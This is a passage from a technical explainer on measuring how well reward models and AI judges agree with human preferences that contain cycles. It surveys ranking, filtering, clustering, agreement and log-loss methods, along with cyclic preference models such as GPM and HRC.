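The round robin raised the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3% when both methods corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, a change of four pairs. Correcting for length mattered much more, changing 17 or 18 pairs. The round robin's improvement seems to be more than an accident of these 20 models, since without the length correction it also did better on average in random subsets of them.

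Its cause is less clear. A round robin reduces the influence of any one opponent, but it collects ten times as many comparisons, which also reduces noise. The Arena ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, so using the same method for the judge may make the two rankings more similar. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that non-transitive human preferences could limit how closely any automatic ranking can match Arena's.

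A full round robin compares each new model with all the others, so adding a model takes more comparisons as the leaderboard grows. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested a tournament that matches a new model with opponents close to its current estimated strength. For 20 models, this takes about five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin.

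### Exact rankings from cyclic preferences

In work from November 2026, Liu, Chen and Yan look for the most likely ranking, the one that a single new vote on every pair would be most likely to reproduce. Finding it is another NP-hard feedback arc problem, in which the penalty for reversing a majority is its log odds instead of its margin in votes. They give a fast, exact solution for one class of cyclic preferences.

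Bradley-Terry gives each item one number. In this class, each item has two, x and y, and

log odds of A over B = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B.

If every y is 1, this reduces to Bradley-Terry. Other values can produce cycles. We can draw each item as an arrow with coordinates x and y, and the algorithm then has three steps:

1. Add a closing arrow that would bring the path back to its start if we laid all the arrows end to end.
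2. Sort the arrows by direction, anticlockwise.
3. Begin just after the closing arrow and read off the items.

The arrows form a closed polygon, and twice its area equals the total log odds in favour of the ranking. Sorting the arrows by direction gives the polygon with the largest area, and so the most likely ranking.

Before the division by ten, the arrows for the four responses at the start of this section are A (4, −3), B (1, 3), C (−3, −4) and D (0, 2). They add up to (2, −2), so the closing arrow is (−2, 2), which points at 135 degrees. Going anticlockwise from there, the next arrows are C at 233 degrees, A at 323, B at 72 and D at 90, so the ranking is C, A, B, D. The method also gives the second most likely ranking, which here is C, A, D, B, the order by win rate. With the milder votes, the first ranking is only 1.2 times as likely as the second.

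The most likely ranking and the one that reverses the fewest majorities often differ. In simulations with random pairwise majorities, they differed for 15% of sets of four items and 64% of sets of 32.

Real preferences don't fit this class exactly, so Liu, Chen and Yan also tested the method as an approximation. They formed 3,600 small data sets from AI judges' scores, each with seven similar AI systems, five questions and one judge. About 35% contained a majority cycle. The judge's scores put the systems in order on each question, so these cycles come from pooling the questions. On the cyclic data sets, the method lost 44% less of the achievable log odds than ranking by each system's total log odds. On the others, ranking systems by how many opponents they beat did better.

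Speed is rarely a problem for a benchmark of ordinary size. An exact search over 18 items took less than half a second in Liu, Chen and Yan's tests. The method is more useful for much larger sets, but it requires votes on every pair, and large leaderboards rarely have those. An exact solution also doesn't remove the conflict in the data. The most likely ranking of the four responses contradicts two of their six majorities, and the reward model that matches five of the majorities still has a tau of 0 against that ranking.

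## Scoring only the pairs that have a defensible order

Researchers who don't want to choose how to break a cycle can leave some pairs undecided and score a model only on the others. The human reference is then a partial order rather than a total order, so it can leave two items unranked relative to each other. It still contains no cycles, and if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.

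One way to get a partial order from votes is to put all items on a common cycle into one unranked class, called a strongly connected component. Two items belong to the same class if a chain of wins leads from each to the other. When every pair has a majority winner, the classes form an order in which every item in a higher class beats every item in a lower one. A single result the other way would complete a cycle and merge the two classes.

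Suppose response A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Then B, C and D form one class ranked below A, and only A's three comparisons have a defensible order.

| Model's ranking | Tau on all six pairs | Tau on the three decidable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 1 |
| A, D, C, B | 0.33 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B, C, D, A | −0.33 | −1 |

The ranking A, B, C, D now scores 1, although no ranking can have a tau above 2/3 on all six pairs. The filter also gives A, D, C, B a higher score than B, A, C, D. Both have a tau of 0.33 on all six pairs, but only A, D, C, B puts the best response first.

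*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes training on artificial data with this structure, using models that can represent cycles. Their accuracy rose first from 50% to 75%, as they learned which response beat the others, and then to 100%, as they learned the cycle. A model that ranks the best response above the others but orders the remaining three pairs at random would score 75% on average.

But grouping can discard far too many pairs. If nine systems are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all nine lie on one cycle and no pairs remain, even though a ranking can match 35 of the 36 majorities. The four responses in the previous section, for which one model's tau ranged from −0.33 to 1, also form a single class, so none of their pairs remain either. Grouping works better for the gourmets, who disagree about the order within each of two groups of foods but prefer one group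 to the other, because it keeps all nine comparisons between the groups.

Filtering out cyclic sets can also leave meaningless orders in the data. If coin tosses decide every pair among three responses, the filter drops the quarter of sets that are cyclic. The rest look perfectly ordered, but no model could predict their order better than chance. A defensible order therefore needs enough votes as well as no cycles.

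### Clusters of translation systems

Organisers of the machine translation workshop WMT dealt with uncertain votes by grouping systems into clusters, which they began publishing in 2013. The method comes from Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*. It uses the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result could vary by resampling the data:

1. Draw judgments at random from the collected ones, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original.
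2. Rank the systems by their average win rate against each opponent.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record each system's ranks.
4. Drop each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, and treat the remaining span as its rank range.
5. Put systems with overlapping ranges in the same cluster.

In their slides for *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015), the organisers called a total ranking "somewhat bogus" because many systems used similar techniques and Lopez had found cycles. For English to Czech that year, they sorted 15 systems into 12 clusters, which left only 4 of the 105 pairs undecided.

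Clusters solve the problem Hopkins and May raised, in which tau favoured a ranking that put one of three closely matched systems above the terrific system. If those three share a cluster, only their comparisons with the terrific system count, so that ranking scores 1/3 and the one with the terrific system first scores 1.

Without clusters, near-ties can make tau unstable. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares how human evaluations ranked nine systems under two conditions. Resampling the 23 source documents gave an average tau of 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.91. The ends of that interval correspond to about 8 and 2 reversed pairs out of 36, and the difference depends largely on which documents are sampled.

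Clusters also discard some differences that the votes support. In the 2012 French–English results that Koehn analysed, the top system's rank range was 1–3 and the fourteenth system's was 12–14. A chain of overlapping ranges linked them, so the first 14 systems formed one cluster and the fifteenth formed another. These clusters order only 14 of the 105 pairs. If we place one system above another whenever their ranges don't overlap, we get a partial order that gives an order for 63.

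More judgments produce more clusters. In Koehn's simulations with 15 systems, 10,000 judgments gave an average of 1.8 clusters and 50,000 gave 5.3. The procedure rarely put systems in the wrong order, but each simulated system had a single average quality, so the simulations did not test how it handles genuine cycles.

Clustering protects against uncertainty about win rates, but it doesn't exclude every cycle from scoring. With enough votes, it can turn a genuine cycle into a complete ranking. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 90%, 80% and 60%, the average win rates are 65% for A, 45% for B and 40% for C. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the bootstrap would almost certainly put the three systems in separate clusters, with A above C, although C beat A. If the three majorities were equal, the bootstrap would keep the systems together.

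### Requiring one response to be better on every constraint

Researchers can also build a partial order from separate criteria instead of votes. *IF-RewardBench* does this for 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, such as a word limit or a required format. For each instruction, one language model wrote eight responses, and two people independently checked whether each response met each constraint, except for constraints that a program could check.

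A pair enters the benchmark only if one response is at least as good as the other on every constraint and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Suppose an instruction asks for fewer than 100 words, three bullet points and no jargon. A response that meets all three dominates one that meets only the first two. But a response that meets only the first two and one that meets only the third are incomparable.

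Pareto dominance can't produce a cycle, because the preferred response in each pair meets more constraints. In a cycle, the number of constraints met would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value. Scoring responses by that number orders every retained pair correctly, so a reward model could in principle get them all right.

Choosing the winner of each pair by which answer does better on two of three criteria can produce a cycle, just as majority voting among three annotators can in the Condorcet paradox. Under Pareto dominance, all three pairs in that cycle are incomparable.

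Annotators then removed ambiguous pairs, such as those in which both responses broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly, or in which the supposedly worse response was better written. Two people had to approve each pair, and 71.2% were kept. The final 9,145 pairs are 39% of all possible pairs among eight responses to each of the 842 instructions.

Even without this review, the dominance rule keeps a smaller share of pairs from instructions with more constraints, and so more competing demands. Across the benchmark, responses met 74.6% of the constraints. If each response met each constraint independently at that rate, one response would dominate the other in 51% of pairs with five constraints and in only 23% with ten.

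| Who ranked the responses | With a checklist of constraints | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | Not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Best dedicated reward model | Not applicable | 0.133 |

The figures are tau-b values averaged over instructions. All the dedicated reward models scored below 0.2, but comparing them with the human score of 0.755 is unfair because the people checked one constraint at a time. The closest comparison is with Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 0.513 on overall judgments, still far above the reward models. Without ties, a model with a tau of 0.133 would choose the better response in about 57% of pairs.

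Cycles in the reference can't explain the human score of 0.755, because there are none. The people who set this baseline had not helped build the benchmark, and they sometimes disagreed with the original annotators about whether a response met a constraint. Ties may also have lowered the score, since responses that meet the same number of constraints rank equally.

*IF-RewardBench* also predicted how well 15 judges would choose the best of eight new responses better than earlier benchmarks did. But the researchers measured the quality of the chosen response by the share of constraints it met, so the test favoured a benchmark built from the same kind of checklist. The result doesn't show that the benchmark predicts which responses people would prefer overall.

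### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

Filtering can also change how an AI judge behaves. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filtered the data used to train judges by removing comparisons that caused cycles. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, had produced the original verdicts by comparing every pair of responses to a question in both presentation orders. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie.

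The method finds the strongly connected components and ranks the responses in each by their total wins, treating equal totals as ties. It keeps only the original verdicts that agree with the resulting order. In the example where A beats everyone and B, C and D form a cycle, those three have one win each, so the method drops all three verdicts between them. In the nine-item example, it drops three verdicts and keeps 33, whereas leaving the whole component unranked would discard all 36.

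Filtering kept about 80% of the training data. Yu and colleagues trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the original or filtered data, then tested them on responses from seven other language models and measured the share of responses that belonged to a non-transitive component. When they tested each copy on the question set it had trained on, the average share was 60% with the original data and 47% with the filtered data. The share stayed at 60% when they removed a random fifth of the data instead, so the improvement came from which comparisons they removed.

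These shares count non-transitive responses, so they differ from the cycle rates reported earlier for other judges. A single reversed verdict can put all seven responses in one component. If a judge declares A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, all three responses count as non-transitive, even though a judge with a consistent order who can't detect small differences would give the same answers.

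Yu and colleagues also checked the filtered comparisons with people.

| | Discarded data | Kept data |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| Agreement between the model and people | 51.2% | 80.6% |

People clearly found it harder to agree on the discarded comparisons. Yet discarding them to remove cycles from the training data barely improved the judges' agreement with people, which rose from 66.5% to 67.1% on average across all the question sets. That change may be within sampling error. The judges did become much more consistent with themselves.

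### Combining several judges

Another approach, called preference-graph denoising, combines several judges' verdicts and then removes the cycles. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add up the verdicts on each pair and look for the feedback arc set with the smallest total weight, meaning the lowest-weight set of preferences whose removal leaves no cycles. They remove it, then rank each response by how many others it beats directly or through a chain of wins.

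In an earlier version of the work, Hu and colleagues used three small judges to choose among ten answers to each question from five benchmarks. Removing cycles from the judges' preferences modestly improved the chosen answers. Their average score rose from 54.9 to 56.1 for the three judges together, and from 53.1 to 55.0 for a single judge with 72 billion parameters.

The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that a true order without cycles exists, and that each judge independently gets each known preference right more than half the time. Under these assumptions, every cycle is an error, and enough judges will almost certainly recover the true order. These assumptions make sense for mathematics and programming, where answers can be right or wrong, but are less convincing for matters of taste. If three judges have the rankings in the Condorcet paradox, all the majorities in the resulting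 cycle have the same weight, so there is no good reason to remove one rather than another.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) applies a similar method to one judge and argues that a verdict is more likely to be wrong if it lies on many cycles. This works well for the nine-item example, where the last item beats the first, because that verdict lies on every cycle. It doesn't help with a three-item cycle, because each verdict lies on exactly one cycle.

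### What the discarded pairs contain

Annotators' low agreement on the pairs that *ELSPR* discards could mean that they were guessing or that they had firm, conflicting preferences. Yu and colleagues recognise both possibilities, noting that judges may create cycles when responses are too similar to tell apart or when each response is better on different criteria. Repeating the questions, as Birnbaum did with gambles, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

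AI judges can also have more than one consistent set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* explains some of their cycles as mixtures of several orderings, which a suitable model can recover from the combined choices. If researchers first delete the conflicting comparisons, they also delete the evidence of multiple orderings.

A reward model that gives each response a single score can agree with every pair in a partial order, but it also ranks the pairs that the order leaves open. Recording that two responses are incomparable takes several scores per response, with one response ranked above another only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sufficient number of scores is NP-hard, and that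 practical methods discard incomparable pairs. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes a training method that adds no comparisons between incomparable responses. With this method, the chatbot learns nothing from a group of responses that contains no clear preference.

Filtering can also change which reward model looks best. Suppose annotators largely agree on 60% of a benchmark's pairs, and the other 40% are contested. The table shows two models' accuracy against the majority on each kind of pair.

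| | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Accuracy on contested pairs | Tau on all pairs | Tau on agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 85% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Model 2 matches more majorities overall, but model 1 scores higher after filtering. The filtered result is the better guide if the contested majorities are mostly noise, but it hides model 2's main advantage if they reflect stable preferences. Filtering raises both scores by removing the hard pairs, so a filtered tau of 0.80 covers only the easier pairs, on which people agree. Benchmark designers should publish the filtered score with the share of pairs they kept and the models' results on the pairs they dropped.

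## Agreement measures that do not need a ranking

Researchers can keep all the votes instead of dropping pairs, and use a measure that works whether or not the human preferences form a ranking. Some of these measures can also score models with cyclic preferences, which AI judges sometimes have.

One example is enough to compare most of these measures: the Condorcet example with a large group of annotators. They split equally among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model ranks the responses A, B, C, which matches the votes as well as any ranking can. A cyclic model compares two responses at a time and has learned the cycle, so in each pair it gives the response that the majority prefers a probability of two thirds.

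### Comparing two tournaments

Tau-a needs only a winner for each pair, so the model's choices don't have to come from scores. If an AI judge compares every pair, its verdicts form a tournament, and tau-a measures how closely that tournament agrees with the human one. The cyclic model agrees with all three majorities and has a tau-a of 1, while the reward model has a tau-a of 1/3.

This measure suits judges that choose between two responses, but it counts a 51% majority as much as a 95% one. It can also reward a model for reproducing errors in the human data. If the human cycle came from sampling error, a model with the true order would score 1/3, while a model that reproduced the cycle would score 1.

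A perfect match on a small set is also weak evidence. Items A, B and C can form only two cycles, one the reverse of the other, so a model with a cycle chosen at random matches the human cycle perfectly half the time. Researchers therefore need many prompts before a high average is strong evidence of agreement.

### Tau divided by its ceiling

Dividing a reward model's tau by the highest tau any ranking can reach shows how close the model comes to the best possible ranking. On the three-item cycle, the highest possible tau is 1/3, so the reward model's tau of 1/3 becomes a score of 1.

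The ratio of tau to its ceiling is noisy on small sets. On a three-item cycle, half of the six possible rankings score 1 and the other half score −1, whereas only one in six scores 1 against a total order. Averaging the ratio across prompts therefore lets the prompts with cycles add the most noise. Dividing the average tau by the average ceiling is safer. With the average ceiling of 0.93 from the earlier example, an average tau of 0.60 becomes 0.64.

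The ratio does not show how much a ranking has to leave out, because a reward model can get 1 by matching only two of three majorities. It also makes sense only for models that produce rankings, because the cyclic model would get 3.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of agreement

Kendall and Babington Smith also devised a measure of agreement among judges who compare items in pairs. If k judges compare n items and a_ij of them prefer item i to item j, the coefficient of agreement is

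u = 2 × Σ C(a_ij, 2) / (C(k, 2) × C(n, 2)) − 1,

where C(a, 2) = a(a − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among a things, and the sum covers each pair of items in both directions. The fraction is the chance that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen pair of items. u is therefore the average tau between two judges, and no judge has to supply a ranking.

Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* gives an example in which eight food critics compare five reasons for choosing a restaurant, such as food, price and location. On average, two critics agree on 62% of the pairs, so u is 0.24. The significance test multiplies u(k − 1) + 1, where k is the number of critics, by the number of pairs and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. The p-value is 0.003, so the critics agree more than they would by chance.

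In the three-item cycle, u is about 1/9 for a large group. With 30 annotators, ten for each ranking, the test gives p = 0.02, so the annotators significantly agree even though no ranking fits their majorities. The coefficient can't distinguish a cycle from an order, because it depends only on the size of each majority.

To use u for evaluation, we can add the model as one more judge and see whether u rises. If t is the model's average tau with the annotators, the new value is

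((k − 1) × u + 2t)/(k + 1),

so u rises whenever t is greater than u. This can be a very low bar. With only three annotators, one for each ranking, u is −1/3, the lowest possible value for three judges. Adding the cyclic model raises it to 0, and adding the reward model raises it to −1/9. But a model that ranks the responses A, C, B, against two of the three majorities, also raises it, to −2/9.

With 100 annotators, one extra judge hardly changes u, so reporting t and u side by side is clearer. In this large group, the reward model's t is 1/9, the same as u, so it agrees with a typical annotator just as well as another annotator does. The cyclic model's t is 1/3.

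### Agreement with each annotator or group

An average tau doesn't show which groups a model agrees with. The reward model's average of 1/9 comes from a tau of 1 with one group and −1/3 with each of the other two, whereas the cyclic model has a tau of 1/3 with all three. A developer who wants to avoid favoring one group over the others needs the tau for each group.

If the groups are unknown, researchers can try to infer them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models:

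p(A beats B) = Σ π_g × [α_g/2 + (1 − α_g) × σ(θ_gA − θ_gB)].

Each component g has its own score θ for every item and accounts for a share π_g of the choices. A fraction α_g of those choices are coin tosses. The logistic function σ turns log odds into a probability.

Fitting the model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare, gave three orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, favored sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored sparing doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status. The third had 15%. Gemma 4 31B, a language model whose answers fit a single ordering, had a rho of 0.68 with the human ordering of largest weight and about 0 with the one of smallest weight. A single correlation with the pooled human ranking would not have shown that difference.

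However, pooled votes often can't identify the groups. If annotators make no errors, majorities of exactly two thirds around a three-item cycle can come only from an equal split among the three rankings. With majorities of 60%, many splits fit equally well. Knowing which votes came from the same annotator narrows the possibilities. In simulations where the true rankings were known, the fitting method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. A model can also match one of several rankings by chance, so its best match overstates how well it agrees.

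### Log loss on new votes

Log loss measures how well a model predicts the size of each majority. It is the average of −log₂(p) over held-out votes, where p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 1 bit per vote.

As in the earlier calculations, the cyclic model predicts 2/3 of the votes correctly, with a log loss of 0.918 bits. The reward model predicts 5/9 correctly, and its lowest possible log loss is 1 bit, which it reaches when all its scores are equal. Any separation between the scores increases the loss. With gaps of 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, the loss is 1.09 bits, because the model is most confident about A and C, the pair it gets wrong. With these scores, the model is more accurate than a coin toss but has a higher log loss.

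Log loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A cyclic model that gave each majority choice a probability of 99% would still predict two thirds of the votes correctly, but its log loss would be 2.22 bits. This matters if people will use the probabilities, but much less if a developer only wants the highest-scoring draft, since multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which draft scores highest. Before comparing reward models, researchers can rescale each model's scores with one multiplier fitted to separate votes. They should also report the loss of a constant 50% forecast and, if there are enough votes per pair, an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a high loss comes from disagreement among people or from a bad model.

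### Splitting the log odds

Researchers can also compare the model's log odds with the human log odds directly:

r = Σ (human × model) / √(Σ human² × Σ model²),

where the sums run over pairs. The ordinary Pearson correlation would first subtract the averages, and those depend on which response in each pair happens to come first.

We can use the Hodge decomposition to compute r separately for the score part and the cyclic part. In the example, the human log odds are entirely cyclic, and the cyclic model has an r of 1. Every reward model has an r of 0, whatever its scores, because score differences sum to zero around a loop. The reward model's tau of 1/3 comes only from the signs.

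Separating the score part from the cyclic part is more useful when both are present. In the earlier cycle with votes of 9–1, 8–2 and 6–4, about 77% of the energy in the log odds is cyclic. A reward model with the best possible scores has an r of 1 on the score part but only 0.48 overall. A developer can see from these two values that the scores need no more work and that the cycle causes the shortfall.

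This requires many votes on each pair, because sampling error inflates the cyclic part. Researchers should test whether the cyclic part exceeds noise before interpreting the cyclic correlation. Singh and Davidov (2026) provide such a test in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* and conclude that preferences that fail it are likely to be intransitive. "Likely" seems too strong for a large data set, because with enough votes the test can detect a cyclic part far too small to reverse any majority.

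### The quality of the chosen response

A developer who uses a reward model to pick one of several responses may care only about which one it picks. One simple check is whether that response belongs to the top cycle, the smallest set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. If one response beats all the others, it is the only member of the top cycle, and the model must pick it to pass. In the three-item cycle, all three responses are members, so any pick passes.

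The check can be far too lenient. In the earlier example, where the last of nine systems beats the first, all nine belong to the top cycle, so a model passes even if it picks the eighth-best system.

Average win rate is a finer measure. In the three-item cycle, every response averages 50%, but whichever one the model chooses, there is another that two thirds of people prefer to it. Choosing at random among the three gives an even chance against any rival. Liu and colleagues study this kind of random choice in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot so that no rival's answers would win more than half the time. They prove that, without ties, the solution mixes several responses if and only if no single response beats all the others.

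*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a score called the Nash average. Two imaginary players each choose a response, possibly at random, and a player's payoff is the log odds that their response beats the other player's. At equilibrium, both use a mixture of responses that no response beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method takes the most even one. A response's Nash average is its average log odds against that mixture.

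If response A beats every other response, the Nash mixture contains only A, and the other responses have negative Nash averages. In the three-item cycle, the mixture gives each response a weight of one third and every Nash average is 0, so no model loses points for choosing one response over another.

The main advantage of Nash averaging is that adding copies of a response doesn't affect the result. Balduzzi and colleagues take a cycle in which each response beats the next 99% of the time and add a copy of C. In a simple average of log odds, A drops from 0 to −1.15 and B rises from 0 to 1.15, because A now loses to two opponents and B beats two. The Nash averages all stay at 0, and the two copies of C share C's third of the mixture. This is useful because leaderboards often include several versions of one model.

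But the mixture's weights are a poor guide to quality. With votes of 9–1, 8–2 and 6–4, the mixture is 35% A, 10% B and 55% C, although C has the lowest average win rate. C gets so much weight because it is the only response that beats A. The Nash averages are again all 0, so the method can't separate the three.

Nash averages can also jump when only a few votes change. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with 82% of the vote, and C narrowly beats A. All three have a Nash average of 0. If a few votes change so that A narrowly beats C, A beats both of the others and B's Nash average falls to −1.5. A reward model that chose B would go from picking a joint winner to making a clear mistake, because of a near-tie between A and C.

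Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method takes an adversarial view and removes control from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that, when agents are scored on tasks, the equilibrium may depend on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data on others. Users also can't give important tasks more weight, because adding copies of a task doesn't change the result.

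### Models that can represent cycles

On several of these measures, a reward model cannot get a perfect score when preferences are cyclic. Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model (GPM), which scored 100% on their constructed cycles, to remove that limit. Like a reward model, it processes each response once, but it returns several numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, each response has two numbers, x and y, and the log odds that A is preferred to B are x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B, the formula that Liu, Chen and Yan use for their exact rankings.

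If we draw each response as an arrow, A beats B when B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced a third of a turn apart, reproduce the example and its two-thirds majorities. Larger versions give each response several arrows and add up their contributions to the log odds. With as many arrows per response as there are responses, they can represent any set of log odds.

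With only one term, the GPM can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The arrows in a cycle must spread over more than half a turn, but no arrow beats others across more than half a turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* therefore proposes the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary reward r:

log odds of A over B = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic term.

The cyclic term has the same form as the GPM. A response with a large enough reward can beat every response in a cycle. On artificial data with this structure, the HRC learned faster than a GPM that used four numbers per response and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM that used two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

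The table gives average scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, for models built on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For GPM and HRC, it gives the best scores among the sizes tested.

| Test | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.9% | 82.3% | Not tested |
| RewardBench, Gemma (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
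| RewardBench, Llama (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6% | 91.9% | Not tested |
| RewardBench, Llama (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The largest gain Zhang and colleagues report, 7.4 points, shrinks to 1.2 in the later paper, mostly because that paper's Bradley-Terry baseline is almost five points better. The HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry ranges from 0.9 to 2.4 points.

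### Real cycles or extra flexibility?

These gains can't come from predicting cycles in the test data, because the labels allow almost none. RewardBench has one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, and most prompts in RewardBench 2 have a single right answer, so a reward model could get every prompt right. A more flexible model might still help if cycles in the training data distort a reward model's scores and the cyclic term fits those cycles instead, but neither paper tests this.

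Other details of the models matter about as much as the cyclic term does. On Llama, removing the HRC constraint that fixes the length of its arrows lowered the RewardBench 2 average by 1.0 point in the smaller version and raised it by 0.6 in the larger one, while the HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry was 0.85 points. The number of prompts in each domain also implies a sampling standard error of roughly 1.3 points for one model's average, though comparisons on the same prompts are more precise. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* emphasises the HRC's results in the Ties domain, but on Llama the HRC's lead there corresponds to one question out of 102.

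The cyclic term may not be purely cyclic, as the paper acknowledges. It leaves a response's overall strength unchanged only if the arrows average to zero. In a trained HRC, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the term also captures some of what an ordinary score would.

Results from chatbot training support the same conclusion. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained chatbots in three rounds, with weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58 on the reward term and 0, 0.29 and 0.42 on the cyclic term. With an HRC built on Llama, this schedule gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 41.9%, the best of the three schedules, and it put the least weight on the cyclic term. Equal weights gave 40.6%, the same as a Bradley-Terry reward model, and a schedule that favoured the cyclic term gave 38.7%. With an HRC built on Gemma, however, equal weights beat Bradley-Terry by 43.0% to 40.1%, so the cyclic term may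 still help.

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022) draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*. Their model learns a preference for each pair from the items' features, without assuming a single score per item, and it predicted preferences better than the score-based version on every real data set they tried. They take this as support for the view that preferences inconsistent with any ranking are everywhere. But it shows only that one score per item, in the form they used, was too restrictive, and the majority preferences could still be consistent with a ranking.

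Balduzzi and colleagues examined a cycle among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo, which adds a cyclic term to each rating, predicted all three correctly. Across eight programs, multidimensional Elo lowered the log loss from 1.41 to 1.27, although both figures come from the same results used to fit the ratings.

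Reward models need a comparable test on human votes. Researchers would collect three responses to each of many prompts and have people vote on all three pairs, then compare the full HRC with its reward term alone and with an equally flexible reward model. If the full HRC predicted new annotators' votes better on the cyclic triads, real cycles would be the likely reason.

### Do free pairwise models fit noise?

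A model that can represent any cycle can also represent any sampling error. For n items, it needs (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 extra parameters, one for each of the cyclic directions that Singh and Davidov count. That is one extra parameter for three items and 171 for 20.

We can estimate how many votes justify the extra parameters. By a standard approximation, each parameter fitted to V votes adds about 0.72/V bits to the average loss on new votes. In the three-item example, representing the cycle takes one extra parameter and lowers the average loss by 0.082 bits, so the gain exceeds the added loss after about nine votes in total. The approximation is rough for so few votes, but a strong cycle among three responses clearly takes little data to learn.

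On Arena votes, a model that fits each pair separately would probably predict new votes slightly worse than Bradley-Terry. Xing's corrected estimate is that Bradley-Terry loses 0.0013 bits per vote by giving each system a single score. The pair-by-pair model avoids that loss but has 43 extra parameters, and estimating them from 15,001 votes loses about 0.0021 bits per vote. The two would predict equally well with around 24,000 votes on the same pairs. For 20 translation systems and 3,200 comparisons, the loss from estimating the extra parameters is about 0.04 bits per comparison, which may be why Hopkins and May's pair-by-pair method was never among the best.

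Models with fewer parameters avoid much of this problem. A GPM that gives each item two numbers has at most 40 parameters for 20 items, instead of 190. Singh and Davidov's method assumes that most possible cycles are absent and adds only the few circular triads that best explain the data.

A held-out test can check whether such a model has found a real pattern, but if researchers hold out random votes, the training data still includes other votes on the same pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses a harder test that holds out every vote on a fifth of the pairs. A model that estimates each pair separately has no basis for predicting those votes. The mixture of orderings predicted them at least as well as Bradley-Terry in most cases, with the largest gains where it had found several orderings. Overfitting can't explain that result, but most of the choices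 came from language models, so the result doesn't show that human cycles are equally predictable.

Researchers with enough annotators can test for cycles more directly by splitting the annotators into two random halves and correlating the cyclic parts of the two halves' log odds. If the correlation is near zero, there is no cyclic pattern for a model to learn, and a model that scores well on matching one half's cycles does so by chance.

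### Choosing a measure

The last two columns of the table give each measure's result on the three-item cycle.

| Purpose | Measure | Cyclic model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether an AI judge sides with the majority on each pair | Agreement between tournaments | 1 | 1/3 |
| See how much better a reward model's ranking could be | Average tau divided by average ceiling | Not applicable | 1 |
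| Compare a model with a typical annotator | Average tau with annotators, next to u (here 1/9) | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| See whether a model favours one group | Tau with each group | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, −1/3, −1/3 |
| Predict how people will vote | Log loss on new votes | 0.918 bits | At least 1 bit |
| Tell wrong scores from missed cycles | Correlation of each part of the log odds | 1 on the cyclic part | 0 overall |
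| Pick one good response | Top cycle, average win rate or Nash average | Any choice is equally good | Any choice is equally good |
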